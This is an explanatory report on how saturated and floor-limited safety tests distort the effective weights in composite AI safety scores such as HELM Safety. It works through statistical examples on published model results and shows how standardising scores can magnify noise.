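# How saturated tests and floor effects change the weights in composite AI safety scores

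## Composite safety scores and tests that stop separating models

A composite safety score combines an AI model's results on several safety tests into a single number. Research groups publish these scores so that people can compare models without reading every result. The makers of a composite give each test a weight, which appears to set how much that kind of safety counts towards the total. But a test's influence on the ranking also depends on how much the models' results on it differ, which the makers do not control.

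In a composite of five tests weighted at 20% each, a test that almost every model passes, with scores from 0.97 to 1.00, adds only 0.006 to the gap between its best and worst models. A test with scores from 0.40 to 0.98 adds 0.116, about nineteen times as much. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) reports similar ranges for six leading models, which scored from 0.92 to 1.00 on one test and from 0.40 to 0.98 on another of equal weight. An evaluator can rescale the clustered scores so that both tests have the same influence on the ranking, but a gap of 0.03 on a test of 100 prompts is only three prompts, which may be due to chance.

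### How composites combine tests

A criterion is one thing that a composite counts, such as refusing harmful requests, and a test supplies the score for it. Its nominal weight is the weight that the composite's makers declare for it. The cohort is the set of models being compared, and a criterion's spread is how much their scores on it differ. The usual measure of spread is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a score from the cohort's average. Nominal weights change only when the makers revise them, but spread depends on both the test and the cohort, so it can change whenever a model joins or leaves the comparison.

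HELM Safety is a composite safety score from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues presented the first version in 2024, with results for 24 models. It combines five existing tests, each chosen for a different type of risk.

| Test | What it measures | Size at launch |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ | Whether a model picks the unbiased answer to multiple-choice questions that invite a stereotype | 58,492 questions |
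| SimpleSafetyTests | Refusal of short and plainly dangerous requests, on subjects such as self-harm and physical harm | 100 prompts |
| HarmBench | Refusal of harmful requests on matters such as harassment, chemical weapons and misinformation | 321 prompts |
| AnthropicRedTeam | Replies to conversations in which testers tried to draw out harmful behaviour | 38,961 attacks |
| XSTest | Balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones that sound dangerous | 450 prompts |

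A typical harmless prompt in XSTest is a programmer's question about how to "kill" a process, meaning stop a running program. A model loses marks for refusing it, so XSTest penalises excessive caution as well as harmful compliance. The BBQ score is the share of correct answers. For the other four tests, two language models rate how harmless or helpful each reply is, and HELM Safety uses the mean of their ratings. All scores lie between 0 and 1, with higher meaning safer. The composite is the mean of the five scores, so each test has a nominal weight of 20%.

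The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, publishes the Risk Index, a composite of six tests in which a lower score means a safer model. The center's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes the tests included at launch in late 2025. Questions from the Virology Capabilities Test measure how useful a model is at answering biology questions that could serve harmful as well as legitimate ends. Agent Red Teaming measures resistance to jailbreaking, the use of crafted prompts to get a model past its safeguards. A third test measures overconfidence by comparing a model's stated confidence with its accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. MASK measures how easily pressure makes a model give answers that it has reason to think false. The last two tests use text-based games. Machiavelli measures strategic deception, and TextQuests Harm measures deliberately harmful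 actions.

The index averages the six results on a scale from 0 to 100, so each test has a nominal weight of one sixth. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest score at launch, 33.6. The two composites share very little content. Four of the five tests in HELM Safety depend on what a model will and will not answer, while half of the Risk Index concerns deception and conduct in games. But they are calculated in nearly the same way, as plain averages of scores that keep their original scale and are not adjusted for spread.

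*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, argues that evaluators should report capability, behaviour under attack and a company's disclosures as separate layers of evidence rather than combine them. This objection is broader than the problem of bunched scores, which arises even for someone who accepts a composite and its nominal weights.

### Ceilings and floors

Scores are less spread out when a test is too easy or too hard for the cohort. They bunch at the top of the scale when the test is too easy, which is called a ceiling effect, and at the bottom when it is too hard, which is called a floor effect.

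Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty and "discrimination" for each question. Discrimination is how sharply a question separates strong models from weak ones. The essay *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* points out that a question every model passes, or every model fails, is useless for separating them. If all the models in a cohort refuse the same 95 prompts of a 100-prompt test, their ranking on that test depends on the other five.

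Models at the very end of a scale are also hard to score. Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench*, an entry in a public data bank of test results, covers 81 models on 400 prompts and fits the results with the Rasch model. This is the simplest form of item response theory, in which the probability of a safe reply depends only on the difference between the model's ability and the prompt's difficulty. One of the 81 models had the same result on every prompt, so the method could not find a finite ability for it. If a model's replies are all safe, a higher ability estimate always fits the data slightly better, so the test puts a lower bound on the model's safety but no upper bound.

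Some safety tests give higher scores to more dangerous models, so an evaluator has to reverse the scores before adding them to a composite in which higher means safer. The main example is dangerous-capability tests, which measure whether a model can do something harmful, such as guiding a novice through a hazardous laboratory procedure. Suppose such a test has 50 tasks and no model in the cohort solves more than one. The capability scores lie between 0 and 0.02, which is a floor effect. The evaluator subtracts each score from 1 and gets safety scores between 0.98 and 1.00. The floor effect has become a ceiling effect, so every model looks equally and almost perfectly safe.

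A test that every model passes because none can do the harmful task has the same effect on the composite as one that every model passes because its developers trained it to refuse. But in the first case, a later model may be able to do the task without anyone having weakened a safeguard, and the scores of a whole cohort could then fall within one generation. The virology questions in the Risk Index seem open to a similar problem. If they measure how useful a model's answers are, a model that knew too little virology to help would score as well as one that knew a great deal and declined.

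### Measuring saturation

A test is saturated when it no longer reliably separates the models being compared, because their scores are near the maximum. If two models score 0.98 and 0.99, the difference may be real, or the order might reverse with another sample of questions from the same source. Developers of benchmarks (standard public tests) seldom check which is true. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 articles on benchmarks, of which 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

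In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured saturation across 60 text-based benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and also near the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. If the scores are indistinguishable but well below that level, they call the benchmark stagnated. The top models on a stagnated benchmark may cluster at 40% because they share a weakness, because the test is too noisy, or because faulty questions lower all their scores, and a new kind of model may separate the scores again. Akhtar and colleagues warn against reading a tight cluster of low scores as a sign that models have solved the task. A dangerous-capability test that no model can yet do is stagnated in this sense, although its scores look like success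 once they are inverted. The definition of saturation does not depend on human performance, since models can all surpass people and still differ from one another.

Their saturation index compares the first and the fifth model on a leaderboard. Write s₁ and s₅ for the two scores, as fractions of 1, and n for the number of questions. The calculation has three steps:

- SE = √[ (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n ]
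- R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE
- index = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the gap, the amount by which the gap would typically vary by chance. R is the gap divided by SE. The index is 1 when the two models tie and falls towards 0 as R grows; a gap of one standard error gives 0.37. Akhtar and colleagues call an index of 0.7 or more high saturation and one of 0.9 or more very high, and they divide lower values into three bins. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the first model scored 99.2% and the fifth 98.2%. The standard error is 0.034, which gives an R of 0.30 and an index of 0.92.

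Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had a high or very high index, including 14 in the very high bin. The share with a high or very high index was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old, a weak trend that was not statistically significant. In a regression on many properties, however, age and number of questions had the most consistent associations with the index. Larger tests tended to be less saturated, partly because of the formula itself: a larger n reduces the standard error, so the same gap yields a lower index. Benchmarks with private questions were no less saturated than public ones, but only four benchmarks were private.

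The figure of 29 depends heavily on how the standard error is calculated. The textbook formula divides by n, the number of questions. Akhtar and colleagues divide by the square root of n, so that 500 questions count as about 22 and 10,000 count as 100. They do this because benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise have tiny standard errors and seem unsaturated for that reason alone. The resulting margin of error is much larger than a statistician would normally assign. With all 500 questions counted, the gap on MATH-500 becomes 1.4 standard errors and the index drops from 0.92 to 0.14, which changes the test's label from the top bin to the second lowest. A gap of 1.4 standard errors is still below the usual threshold of about two, so the finding that the test does not separate these models stands.

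When Akhtar and colleagues used the actual number of questions, 18.3% of the benchmarks (11 of 60) stayed in the same bin. The others must have moved to a lower bin, since a larger sample can only lower the index. When they compared the first model with the third instead of the fifth, 48.3% stayed in the same bin. Most of the moves were to a neighbouring bin, and the order of the benchmarks from most to least saturated hardly changed, with rank correlations of about 0.9. The study therefore ranks benchmarks by saturation fairly well but doesn't reliably show how many are saturated in an absolute sense.

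The index also covers only the first of the two conditions. It takes the best score so far as the ceiling, so the top model is always at the ceiling. LiveBench, a regularly updated benchmark, has an index of 0.99 although its best models score only about 79%, and Akhtar and colleagues describe it as a case of stagnation. Some of the 29 may therefore be hard tests on which scores could still rise substantially.

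### The evidence on safety tests

The finding that nearly half of the 60 benchmarks are saturated is mostly about knowledge, reasoning and coding, because very few of them concern safety. Judging by their titles, only AIR-Bench is a safety test. It takes its risk categories from government regulations and company policies. The closest other benchmark is TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods and has a moderate index of 0.55. None of the five tests in HELM Safety is in the sample. Humanity's Last Exam is included and has a low index of 0.22, but that index is based on correct answers, whereas the Risk Index uses the same questions to measure overconfidence.

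An evaluator also cannot apply the formula directly to safety tests, because it suits scores that are averages of right and wrong answers. Akhtar and colleagues note that tests scored by judges need separate error estimates, and four of the five tests in HELM Safety use judges. Two judge models may disagree about a reply or decline to rate it, which adds error that the number of prompts does not capture.

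Kaiyom and colleagues, who created HELM Safety, wrote in 2024 that the high scores of the top models indicated "potential saturation" and called for more difficult tests. They also gave a reason to keep checking the easy ones. They had chosen SimpleSafetyTests, whose requests almost anybody would recognise as harmful, as a kind of lower bound. GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B, two prominent models of the time, each refused all of its requests except one, for an email persuading strangers to send the writer money. A single failure in 100 hardly changes a composite score, even when the request was meant to be an easy case.

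Stanford AIMS's *Measurement Data Bank*, which also holds the *HarmBench* data above, provides more recent evidence. It stores question-by-question results for 270 benchmarks and labels benchmarks as saturated with "Yes", "No" or "Unknown". Its entries for *SimpleSafetyTests*, *HarmBench*, *XSTest*, *BBQ* and *Anthropic Red Team* use results for 81 models from a later version of the HELM Safety leaderboard, and all five are labelled "Yes". *AIR-Bench 2024*, with 66 models, is also labelled "Yes". *OR-Bench*, which like *XSTest* tests for needless refusals, is labelled "Unknown". The entries give no rule for assigning the labels, which limits how far the labels can be relied on.

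The label seems to depend on the cohort. The data bank has a second entry for *XSTest*, with the same 450 prompts but only five model configurations, and its status is "No". The grading also differs, so the cohort may not be the whole explanation. The change in status would fit Ulurmak and Kurban's general claim that saturation depends on the models and the protocol, and that no fixed score marks its onset. Protocol matters for HarmBench in particular. The HELM Safety leaderboard gives each harmful request to the model directly, whereas the original test applies 16 attack methods to the requests. When Kaiyom and colleagues tried one such method on nine models, the scores fell by about a quarter on average.

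HarmBench is also the exception among the five tests. Its saturation status is "Yes", but the six leading models of 2025 scored from 0.40 to 0.98 on it. Akhtar and colleagues define saturation by the top of a leaderboard, and if the data bank follows a similar rule, five of the 81 models scoring near 1.00 would be enough for a "Yes", however low the rest scored. A composite, however, ranks all the models in its cohort. Among those six, the first and the fifth are 0.51 apart on HarmBench, several times the standard error even under the cautious formula. An evaluator who dropped the test because of its status would remove the largest differences in the table.

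## Why a plain average stops counting a saturated test

A test's influence on the ranking depends on both its nominal weight and how spread out its scores are. Its effective weight, which reflects both, is the share of the composite's variance (the standard deviation squared) across the cohort that comes from that test.

### How to calculate an effective weight

Let x₁, x₂ and so on stand for a model's scores on the criteria, and w₁, w₂ and so on for their nominal weights, which add up to 1. The composite C is the weighted sum:

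- C = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

The derivation needs one more quantity, the covariance of two sets of scores. For each model, take its distance from the cohort's mean on one measure, multiply it by its distance from the mean on the other, and average these products over the cohort. The covariance is positive when models that do well on one measure tend to do well on the other. The covariance of a measure with itself is its variance, so the variance of the composite splits into one term for each criterion:

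- Var(C) = Cov(C, C) = w₁Cov(x₁, C) + w₂Cov(x₂, C) + …
- effective weight of criterion 1 = w₁Cov(x₁, C) / Var(C)

The effective weights of all the criteria add up to 100%. Writing out C inside the covariance shows what goes into each term:

- w₁Cov(x₁, C) = w₁²Var(x₁) + w₁w₂Cov(x₁, x₂) + w₁w₃Cov(x₁, x₃) + …

The squared term comes from the criterion's own spread. The rest comes from its overlap with other criteria, and the formula splits each overlap equally between the two criteria involved. If the criteria are uncorrelated, the overlap is zero, and a criterion's effective weight is proportional to its variance times the square of its nominal weight. If a test's spread then shrinks to a tenth of its former size, its term shrinks to a hundredth. To make up for this, the composite's makers would have to multiply the test's nominal weight by ten relative to the others.

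Correlation with other tests cannot preserve the effective weight of a test whose scores no longer vary. The covariance of two quantities is never larger than the product of their standard deviations, so a test's effective weight is at most its nominal weight times its standard deviation, divided by the standard deviation of the composite. This limit falls to zero as the models' scores on one test converge while the other tests still separate them. If all the tests saturate together, however, the effective weights need not change, because they are shares of whatever variance is left. Five equally saturated tests could each supply 20% of the composite's variance even when that variance is mostly noise.

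Statisticians who study composite indicators, such as rankings of countries and universities, have long known about this. Saltelli, Saisana and Paruolo, in *Weights and importance in linear aggregation* (2011), point out that a variable with a small variance can have no influence on a composite unless it carries nearly all the weight. The same can happen to a group of variables that together hold half of the nominal weight. The paper measures influence with a related quantity, the correlation ratio.

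### Six models on HELM Safety

The Future of Life Institute retrieved HELM Safety results for six leading models on 3 November 2025. The table gives all of its scores, which the institute rounds to two decimals. The standard deviations, effective weights and three-decimal averages are new calculations from those rounded scores.

| | HarmBench | SimpleSafetyTests | BBQ | AnthropicRedTeam | XSTest | Average |
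|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.982 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.970 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.914 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.906 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.866 |
| Grok-4 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.838 |
| Standard deviation | 0.213 | 0.027 | 0.020 | 0.015 | 0.012 | 0.051 |
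| Nominal weight | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 100% |
| Effective weight | 82.2% | 8.7% | 4.6% | 4.0% | 0.5% | 100% |

HarmBench's covariance with the composite is 0.01089 and the composite's variance is 0.00265, so HarmBench's effective weight is 0.2 × 0.01089 / 0.00265, or about 82%. Of this, 68 percentage points come from HarmBench's own variance and 14 from its covariance with the other tests.

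SimpleSafetyTests has the next largest effective weight, at 8.7%, but 7.0 points of that come from its overlap with HarmBench and only 1.1 from its own spread. The two models that lead on HarmBench have perfect scores on SimpleSafetyTests, and Grok-4 is last on both. XSTest has almost no overlap with HarmBench (their correlation is only 0.08), and its effective weight is 0.5%. Rounding could change that figure by more than a point in either direction, so it is best read as close to zero. XSTest measures the balance between caution and helpfulness, so the composite hardly distinguishes these six models by that balance, even though it nominally gives it a fifth of the weight.

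The models rank in the same order by average as they do on HarmBench, except that two nearly tied models swap places. Llama 4 Maverick is 0.01 ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro on HarmBench and 0.008 behind it in the average. If the XSTest scores were reassigned in reverse order, with the best model getting the worst score and so on, those two models would tie in the average and the rest of the order would stay the same.

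Even without HarmBench, the averages of the remaining four tests put the models in this cohort in the same order, except that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 tie for first place. The gap between first and last, however, drops from 0.144 to 0.035. A test with a high effective weight accounts for much of the difference between composite scores, but the other tests may still give the same order.

The concentration matters when the tests disagree. The ranges of the four saturated tests are 0.08, 0.06, 0.04 and 0.04, which add up to 0.22. Within those ranges, a model that leads another on HarmBench by more than 0.22 will have the higher average, even if it comes bottom on the other four tests and its rival comes top. GPT-5 leads Grok-4 on HarmBench by 0.58. Averaging here almost amounts to ranking models by HarmBench and using the other tests to settle close cases.

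The saturated tests still raise the level of the composite. They add between 0.758 and 0.786 to every model's average, so Grok-4 scores 0.84 overall despite scoring only 0.40 on HarmBench. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, shows the same compression across a much larger group. Most models released in 2024 and 2025 have a HELM Safety mean between 0.90 and 0.98, and the report suggests that they are converging on a "safety ceiling" where the tests may be too coarse to separate them. Part of that convergence comes from averaging, which divides any difference on a single test by five.

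When tests have similar spreads, a plain average doesn't concentrate influence like this, and equal nominal weights are a fair guide to influence. The Future of Life Institute (2025) also gives AIR-Bench results for eight models in four risk areas, such as societal and legal risks. The models still differ widely in each area, with ranges from 0.37 to 0.70. If the four areas count equally, which matches the published averages, their effective weights run from 18% to 32%, against a nominal 25%.

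### The same weights half a year later

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) includes a newer set of HELM Safety results, retrieved on 31 May 2026. The composite had the same five tests, but the leading developers had replaced their models. Gemini 3.1 Pro has a BBQ score of 0.00 and a published average of 0.87, which fits its other scores only if the zero is left out. Without that model, the same calculation on the remaining seven gives very different effective weights.

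| Test | Nominal weight | Effective weight, November 2025 | Effective weight, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 20% | 82% | 33% |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 20% | 9% | 8% |
| BBQ | 20% | 5% | 48% |
| AnthropicRedTeam | 20% | 4% | 3% |
| XSTest | 20% | 0.5% | 8% |

BBQ's share rose from 5% to 48% because its standard deviation rose from 0.02 to 0.31. Four of the seven models scored at least 0.94 on it, but Grok 4.3 scored 0.63, DeepSeek V4 Pro 0.49 and Mistral Large 0.14. Including Gemini 3.1 Pro's zero would raise BBQ's share to 58%.

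These scores are doubtful measures of bias. BBQ questions have three possible answers, so guessing would earn about 0.33, and Mistral Large scores well below that. HELM Safety marks BBQ by exact match, as the Future of Life Institute notes, so a model that chooses the right option can lose the mark by writing it in an unexpected form. If formatting explains much of the spread, nearly half of the variance in this safety composite may have little to do with safety.

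### Tests that are saturated only at the top

A test can also have a large effective weight across a whole cohort but no weight among the models that interest most readers. EuroSafeAI's *Safe AI Certificate for Europe and Humanity* ranks 17 models on criteria that include respect for human rights, support for democracy and historical accuracy. EuroSafeAI marks the data as preliminary. It describes four dimensions, but the table shows three numbers for each model, and the overall scores match the plain mean of those three.

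On one of the three dimensions, the top five models all score 100, the next eight score between 93 and 99, and the last four score 87, 87, 78 and 68. Its effective weight across all 17 models is 52%, well above its nominal third. But the effective weight of a test depends on the cohort, and the calculation can be repeated for any part of the table:

| Models compared | Effective weight of this dimension |
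|---|---|
| All 17 | 52% |
| Top five | 0% |
| Bottom five | 90% |

Among the top five, this dimension adds the same 33.3 points to every overall score, so their order depends only on the other two dimensions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leads GPT-5.5 by five points overall because of a 15-point lead on one of those two. Among the bottom five, the order depends almost entirely on the dimension where the top five tie.

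As with HarmBench, the label "saturated" would fit the leading models but would be a bad reason to remove the dimension. Buyers considering a weaker model would lose the score that best distinguishes those models. The 52% figure can mislead in the opposite direction, because it doesn't show that the dimension contributes nothing among the leading models.

### When a floor ends

A test that no model can do has as little effective weight as one that every model passes, but its scores can spread out suddenly. ARC-AGI-3, which measures capability rather than safety, is a recent example of such a test. It puts a model into unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the model has to work out the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation, which created the test, reports in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that people can solve all the games, while the best score among leading AI systems was about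 0.5% as of March 2026.

In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface and lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. With a harness that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps, Astra scored 99.9%.

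Suppose that six models take five uncorrelated tests, each with a nominal weight of 20%. Scores on four of the tests have a standard deviation of 0.10, but on the fifth, every model scores between 0 and 0.005. The fifth test's standard deviation is then at most 0.0025, so its effective weight is below 0.02%. Doubling its nominal weight or removing the test would have no visible effect on the ranking.

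Now one model reaches 0.627 on the fifth test while the other five stay at 0.005. The calculation has four steps:

- The model's average rises by 0.2 × 0.622, or 0.124.
- The standard deviation of the fifth test becomes 0.232, and its variance 0.054.
- The variances of the other four tests still add up to 4 × 0.01, or 0.04.
- The effective weight of the fifth test is 0.054 / (0.054 + 0.04), or 57%.

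The standard deviation of the composite was 0.04 before the jump. With the nominal weights unchanged, the model has gained about three times that amount from a single test, which would probably be enough to move it from the bottom of the cohort to the top.

For the same model on the same test, the effective weight also depends on testing details that few readers of a composite would see. Astra's score of 99.9% on the other harness would give an effective weight of 77%. On the Standard harness, ARC Prize found that Astra scored only 17.5% at low reasoning effort, which would give an effective weight of 9%.

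The new influence may also be temporary. If two more models in the hypothetical cohort reach 0.627, the fifth test's effective weight rises to 71%. It then falls as the remaining models catch up, returning to zero when all six have the same score. A test that models master one after another therefore has the most influence when about half of the cohort has mastered it, and very little when almost none or almost all have.

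For a dangerous-capability test, the jump would lower the composite. Reversing the scores doesn't change their variance, so the effective weight would change in the same way, but the safety average of the model that gained the capability would fall by 0.124. After years of having almost no effect on the composite, the test would sharply lower the score of the first model that could do the dangerous tasks. The composite wouldn't drop beforehand, because a model that came close to success on every task would get the same test score as one that had made no progress.

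### What a model can still lose on an easy test

Effective weight describes only the differences that a cohort happens to show. If a model's score changed, the effect on its composite would still depend on the nominal weight. Saltelli and colleagues explain that the weights in a weighted sum set the exchange rate between criteria, so if one weight is twice another, half a point on the heavier criterion makes up for a full point on the lighter one. In an equally weighted average, the exchange rate is one for one, however closely the scores bunch together.

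Suppose a new version of GPT-5 scored 0.50 instead of 1.00 on SimpleSafetyTests and the same as before on the other tests. Its average would fall from 0.982 to 0.882, and it would drop from first place to fourth among the six models. That one result would raise the effective weight of SimpleSafetyTests from 9% to 22%.

In the November 2025 HELM Safety results, the six models scored between 0.95 and 0.99 on XSTest, and the test had almost no effect on the ranking. In May 2026, GLM 5.1, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored 0.46 on it, while the other six models in the comparison scored at least 0.90. If GLM 5.1 had scored the cohort's median of 0.94 on XSTest, it would have averaged 0.908 instead of 0.812 and placed fourth instead of fifth. An evaluator who had removed XSTest in November because it no longer separated models would have missed GLM 5.1's low score.

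A saturated test can therefore raise a model's average very little, but it can lower it a good deal. Perfect scores on all four saturated tests in November would have raised Grok-4's average by only 0.042. Raising its HarmBench score from 0.40 to Llama 4 Maverick's 0.66 would have added 0.052.

The most a model can lose by failing a test is also limited to that test's nominal weight. SimpleSafetyTests has the most plainly dangerous requests in the composite, but a model that complied with all of them and had perfect scores on the other four tests would still average 0.80. In the May 2026 results, that would put it well ahead of Mistral Large, which averaged 0.67 and scored 0.91 on SimpleSafetyTests.

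## Why standardised scores magnify noise in a saturated test

An evaluator who wants a saturated test to regain its influence can standardise the scores, so that every test has the same spread before the weights apply. The usual method replaces each score with a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the model lies above or below the cohort's mean:

- z = (score − mean) / standard deviation

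The z-scores on every test have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the composite is their weighted sum. For the six models in the November 2025 HELM Safety results, standardising raises XSTest's effective weight from 0.5% to 11% and cuts HarmBench's from 82% to 26%. The effective weights still differ from the nominal 20% because some tests overlap more than others. Standardising also changes how much a point on each test adds to the composite.

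### The exchange rate between tests

If two models differ by d points on a test with nominal weight w, the test adds w × d to the gap between their weighted averages of raw scores. With z-scores, it adds w × d / SD, where SD is the standard deviation of the cohort's scores on that test. Each raw point therefore adds w / SD, which grows without limit as the SD approaches zero. Halving the SD doubles the effect of each point, even when the remaining differences are noise.

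The standard deviation is 0.2127 on HarmBench and 0.0121 on XSTest. With equal nominal weights, one point on XSTest counts as much as 17.5 points on HarmBench. A lead of 0.01 on XSTest, which is four or five prompts out of 450, makes up for a deficit of 0.175 on HarmBench.

The comparison between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro is an example of this effect. The z-scores in the table were calculated for this report from the rounded scores that the Future of Life Institute published, and the sums use unrounded z-scores.

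| Test | Claude score | Gemini score | Claude z-score | Gemini z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.92 | 0.65 | 1.13 | −0.14 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.85 | −0.24 |
| BBQ | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.50 | 0.00 |
| AnthropicRedTeam | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 1.48 |
| XSTest | 0.96 | 0.99 | −0.69 | 1.79 |
| Sum | | | 2.90 | 2.88 |

Claude's lead of 0.27 on HarmBench becomes 1.27 in z-scores. Gemini's lead of 0.03 on XSTest becomes 2.47, almost twice as much. The two models end up almost level, although Gemini gave unsafe replies to about a third of HarmBench's requests and Claude to fewer than a tenth.

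Z-scores and plain averages put the six models in the same order, but standardising almost eliminates the distance between these two models. That distance is 39% of the gap between the first and last models in the plain averages and 0.2% in the z-sums.

Rounding alone could reverse the order. If Gemini's published XSTest score of 0.99 were rounded from 0.992, a difference of less than one prompt in 450, Gemini's sum would be 2.93 and Claude's 2.91.

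### When only one model differs

The extreme case is a test on which all models but one have the same score. Suppose that n − 1 models score a and the last one scores a − d. The odd model's z-score follows in four steps:

- The mean is a − d/n, so the odd model lies d(n − 1)/n below it and each of the others lies d/n above it.
- The variance is [ (n − 1)² + (n − 1) ] × d² / n³, which simplifies to (n − 1)d² / n².
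- The standard deviation is d√(n − 1) / n.
- The odd model's z-score is −d(n − 1)/n divided by d√(n − 1)/n, which is −√(n − 1).

The shortfall d cancels out, so the z-score depends only on the number of models. It is also the lowest z-score that any model in a cohort of that size can have. (Some software divides by n − 1 instead of n when it calculates the variance. That changes the value slightly, but d still cancels.)

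If nine of ten models tie on a test and the tenth scores lower, the tenth gets a standardised score of −3 and each of the others gets 1/3. So when the nine pass all 10,000 prompts of a test, the tenth gets −3 whether it fails one prompt or all of them. To make up for a single failure, it would need a lead of 3.33 standard deviations on another test of equal weight, or 0.71 on a test as spread out as HarmBench.

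One failure in 10,000 may well be due to chance. If all ten models have the same true failure rate of one in 100,000, there is still about a 39% probability that exactly one of them fails at least once on the test. That model would then receive the largest penalty the formula allows, even though its true failure rate is the same as the others'.

If every model has the same score, the standard deviation is zero and the z-score is undefined. An evaluator needs a rule for this case, such as giving every model a z-score of 0. Under that rule, the first failure by one model in a cohort of ten lowers that model's z-score from 0 to −3.

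Grok-4's result on SimpleSafetyTests comes close to this pattern. It scored 0.92 while the other five models scored between 0.97 and 1.00, so its z-score is −2.06. The lowest possible z-score in a group of six is −2.24.

### How much of the spread is real

Classical test theory, the statistical theory behind much exam scoring, treats each observed score as a true score plus an error. If the errors are unrelated to the true scores, the variances add up:

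- observed variance = true variance + error variance
- reliability = true variance / observed variance = 1 − error variance / observed variance

Reliability runs from 0, where all of the spread in scores is error, to 1, where all of it reflects real differences between models. Like the saturation index of Akhtar and colleagues, it compares differences with their likely error, but it does so for the whole cohort.

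Standardising sets the observed variance of every test to 1, regardless of how much of that variance is error. A test with a reliability of 0.3 therefore enters the composite with the same variance as a test with a reliability of 0.99, even though 70% of its variance is error.

The error variance can't be observed directly, but it can be estimated from the number of prompts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions on a test as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible questions. If a model passes a share p of n independent questions, each marked pass or fail, the error variance of its score is p(1 − p)/n. The table applies this formula to the HELM Safety scores, using the prompt counts from the benchmark's launch, and averages the result over the models. For the observed variance, the table divides by one less than the number of models, the usual correction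 when estimating a larger population's variance from a small sample.

| Test | Prompts | Observed variance | Error variance | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 321 | 0.054280 | 0.000537 | 0.99 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 0.000907 | 0.000220 | 0.76 |
| SimpleSafetyTests without Grok-4 | 100 | 0.000170 | 0.000117 | 0.31 |
| XSTest | 450 | 0.000177 | 0.000068 | 0.62 |

By this estimate, about two fifths of the variance on XSTest would be error. The share is lower on SimpleSafetyTests only because of Grok-4. Among the other five models, more than two thirds of the variance would be error, so the test shows that Grok-4 is worse than the others but gives little information about how those five rank.

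A test's reliability tends to fall as models improve, even if the relative differences between them stay the same. Suppose all six models cut their failure rates on XSTest to a tenth of the present level. The true variance would fall to a hundredth of its present value, because variance scales with the square of the differences, but the error variance would fall only to about a tenth, because it is roughly proportional to the failure rate. Reliability would drop from 0.62 to about 0.13, and an evaluator would need around 4,500 prompts to restore it. With standardised scores, the test would keep the same influence on the composite despite this drop.

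Using the same error estimates, the gap between Claude's and Gemini's plain averages is 0.056, with a standard error of about 0.007, so the gap is more than seven standard errors. This standard error counts only HarmBench, SimpleSafetyTests and XSTest, because the other two tests had tens of thousands of questions at launch and would add little. The gap between the models' z-sums is 0.02, with a standard error of about 1.1 when the cohort's means and standard deviations are held fixed. After standardising, the clear difference between the two models can no longer be distinguished from noise.

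That result holds even if Gemini's XSTest lead is real, which it probably is, since it is nearly three standard errors by the same formula. Standardising here turns a small real difference into a large difference in score, and it multiplies the error around that difference by the same factor.

### What the estimates assume

All four reliabilities depend on assumptions that could make them too high or too low. The formula assumes that every reply is marked 0 or 1. Stanford AIMS supports this assumption, since it stores the HELM Safety results for XSTest in that form for 81 models and 450 prompts. But HELM Safety averages the ratings of two judge models, and some averages may fall between 0 and 1. Miller points out that the formula overstates the error when scores are fractional.

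The formula gives a perfect score an error of zero, which is too low. A model that truly fails 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing all 100 prompts of SimpleSafetyTests. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both have perfect scores on that test, so its reliability is probably lower than the value in the table.

The prompts may also not be independent. Miller found that when questions come in related groups, such as several questions about the same passage, the correct standard error can be more than three times the simple one. On XSTest, a standard error about 60% larger would account for all the observed variance. However, XSTest pairs harmless prompts with dangerous lookalikes. A very cautious model would tend to pass the dangerous one and fail the harmless one, so the errors within a pair could partly cancel, and the simple formula would then overstate the standard error.

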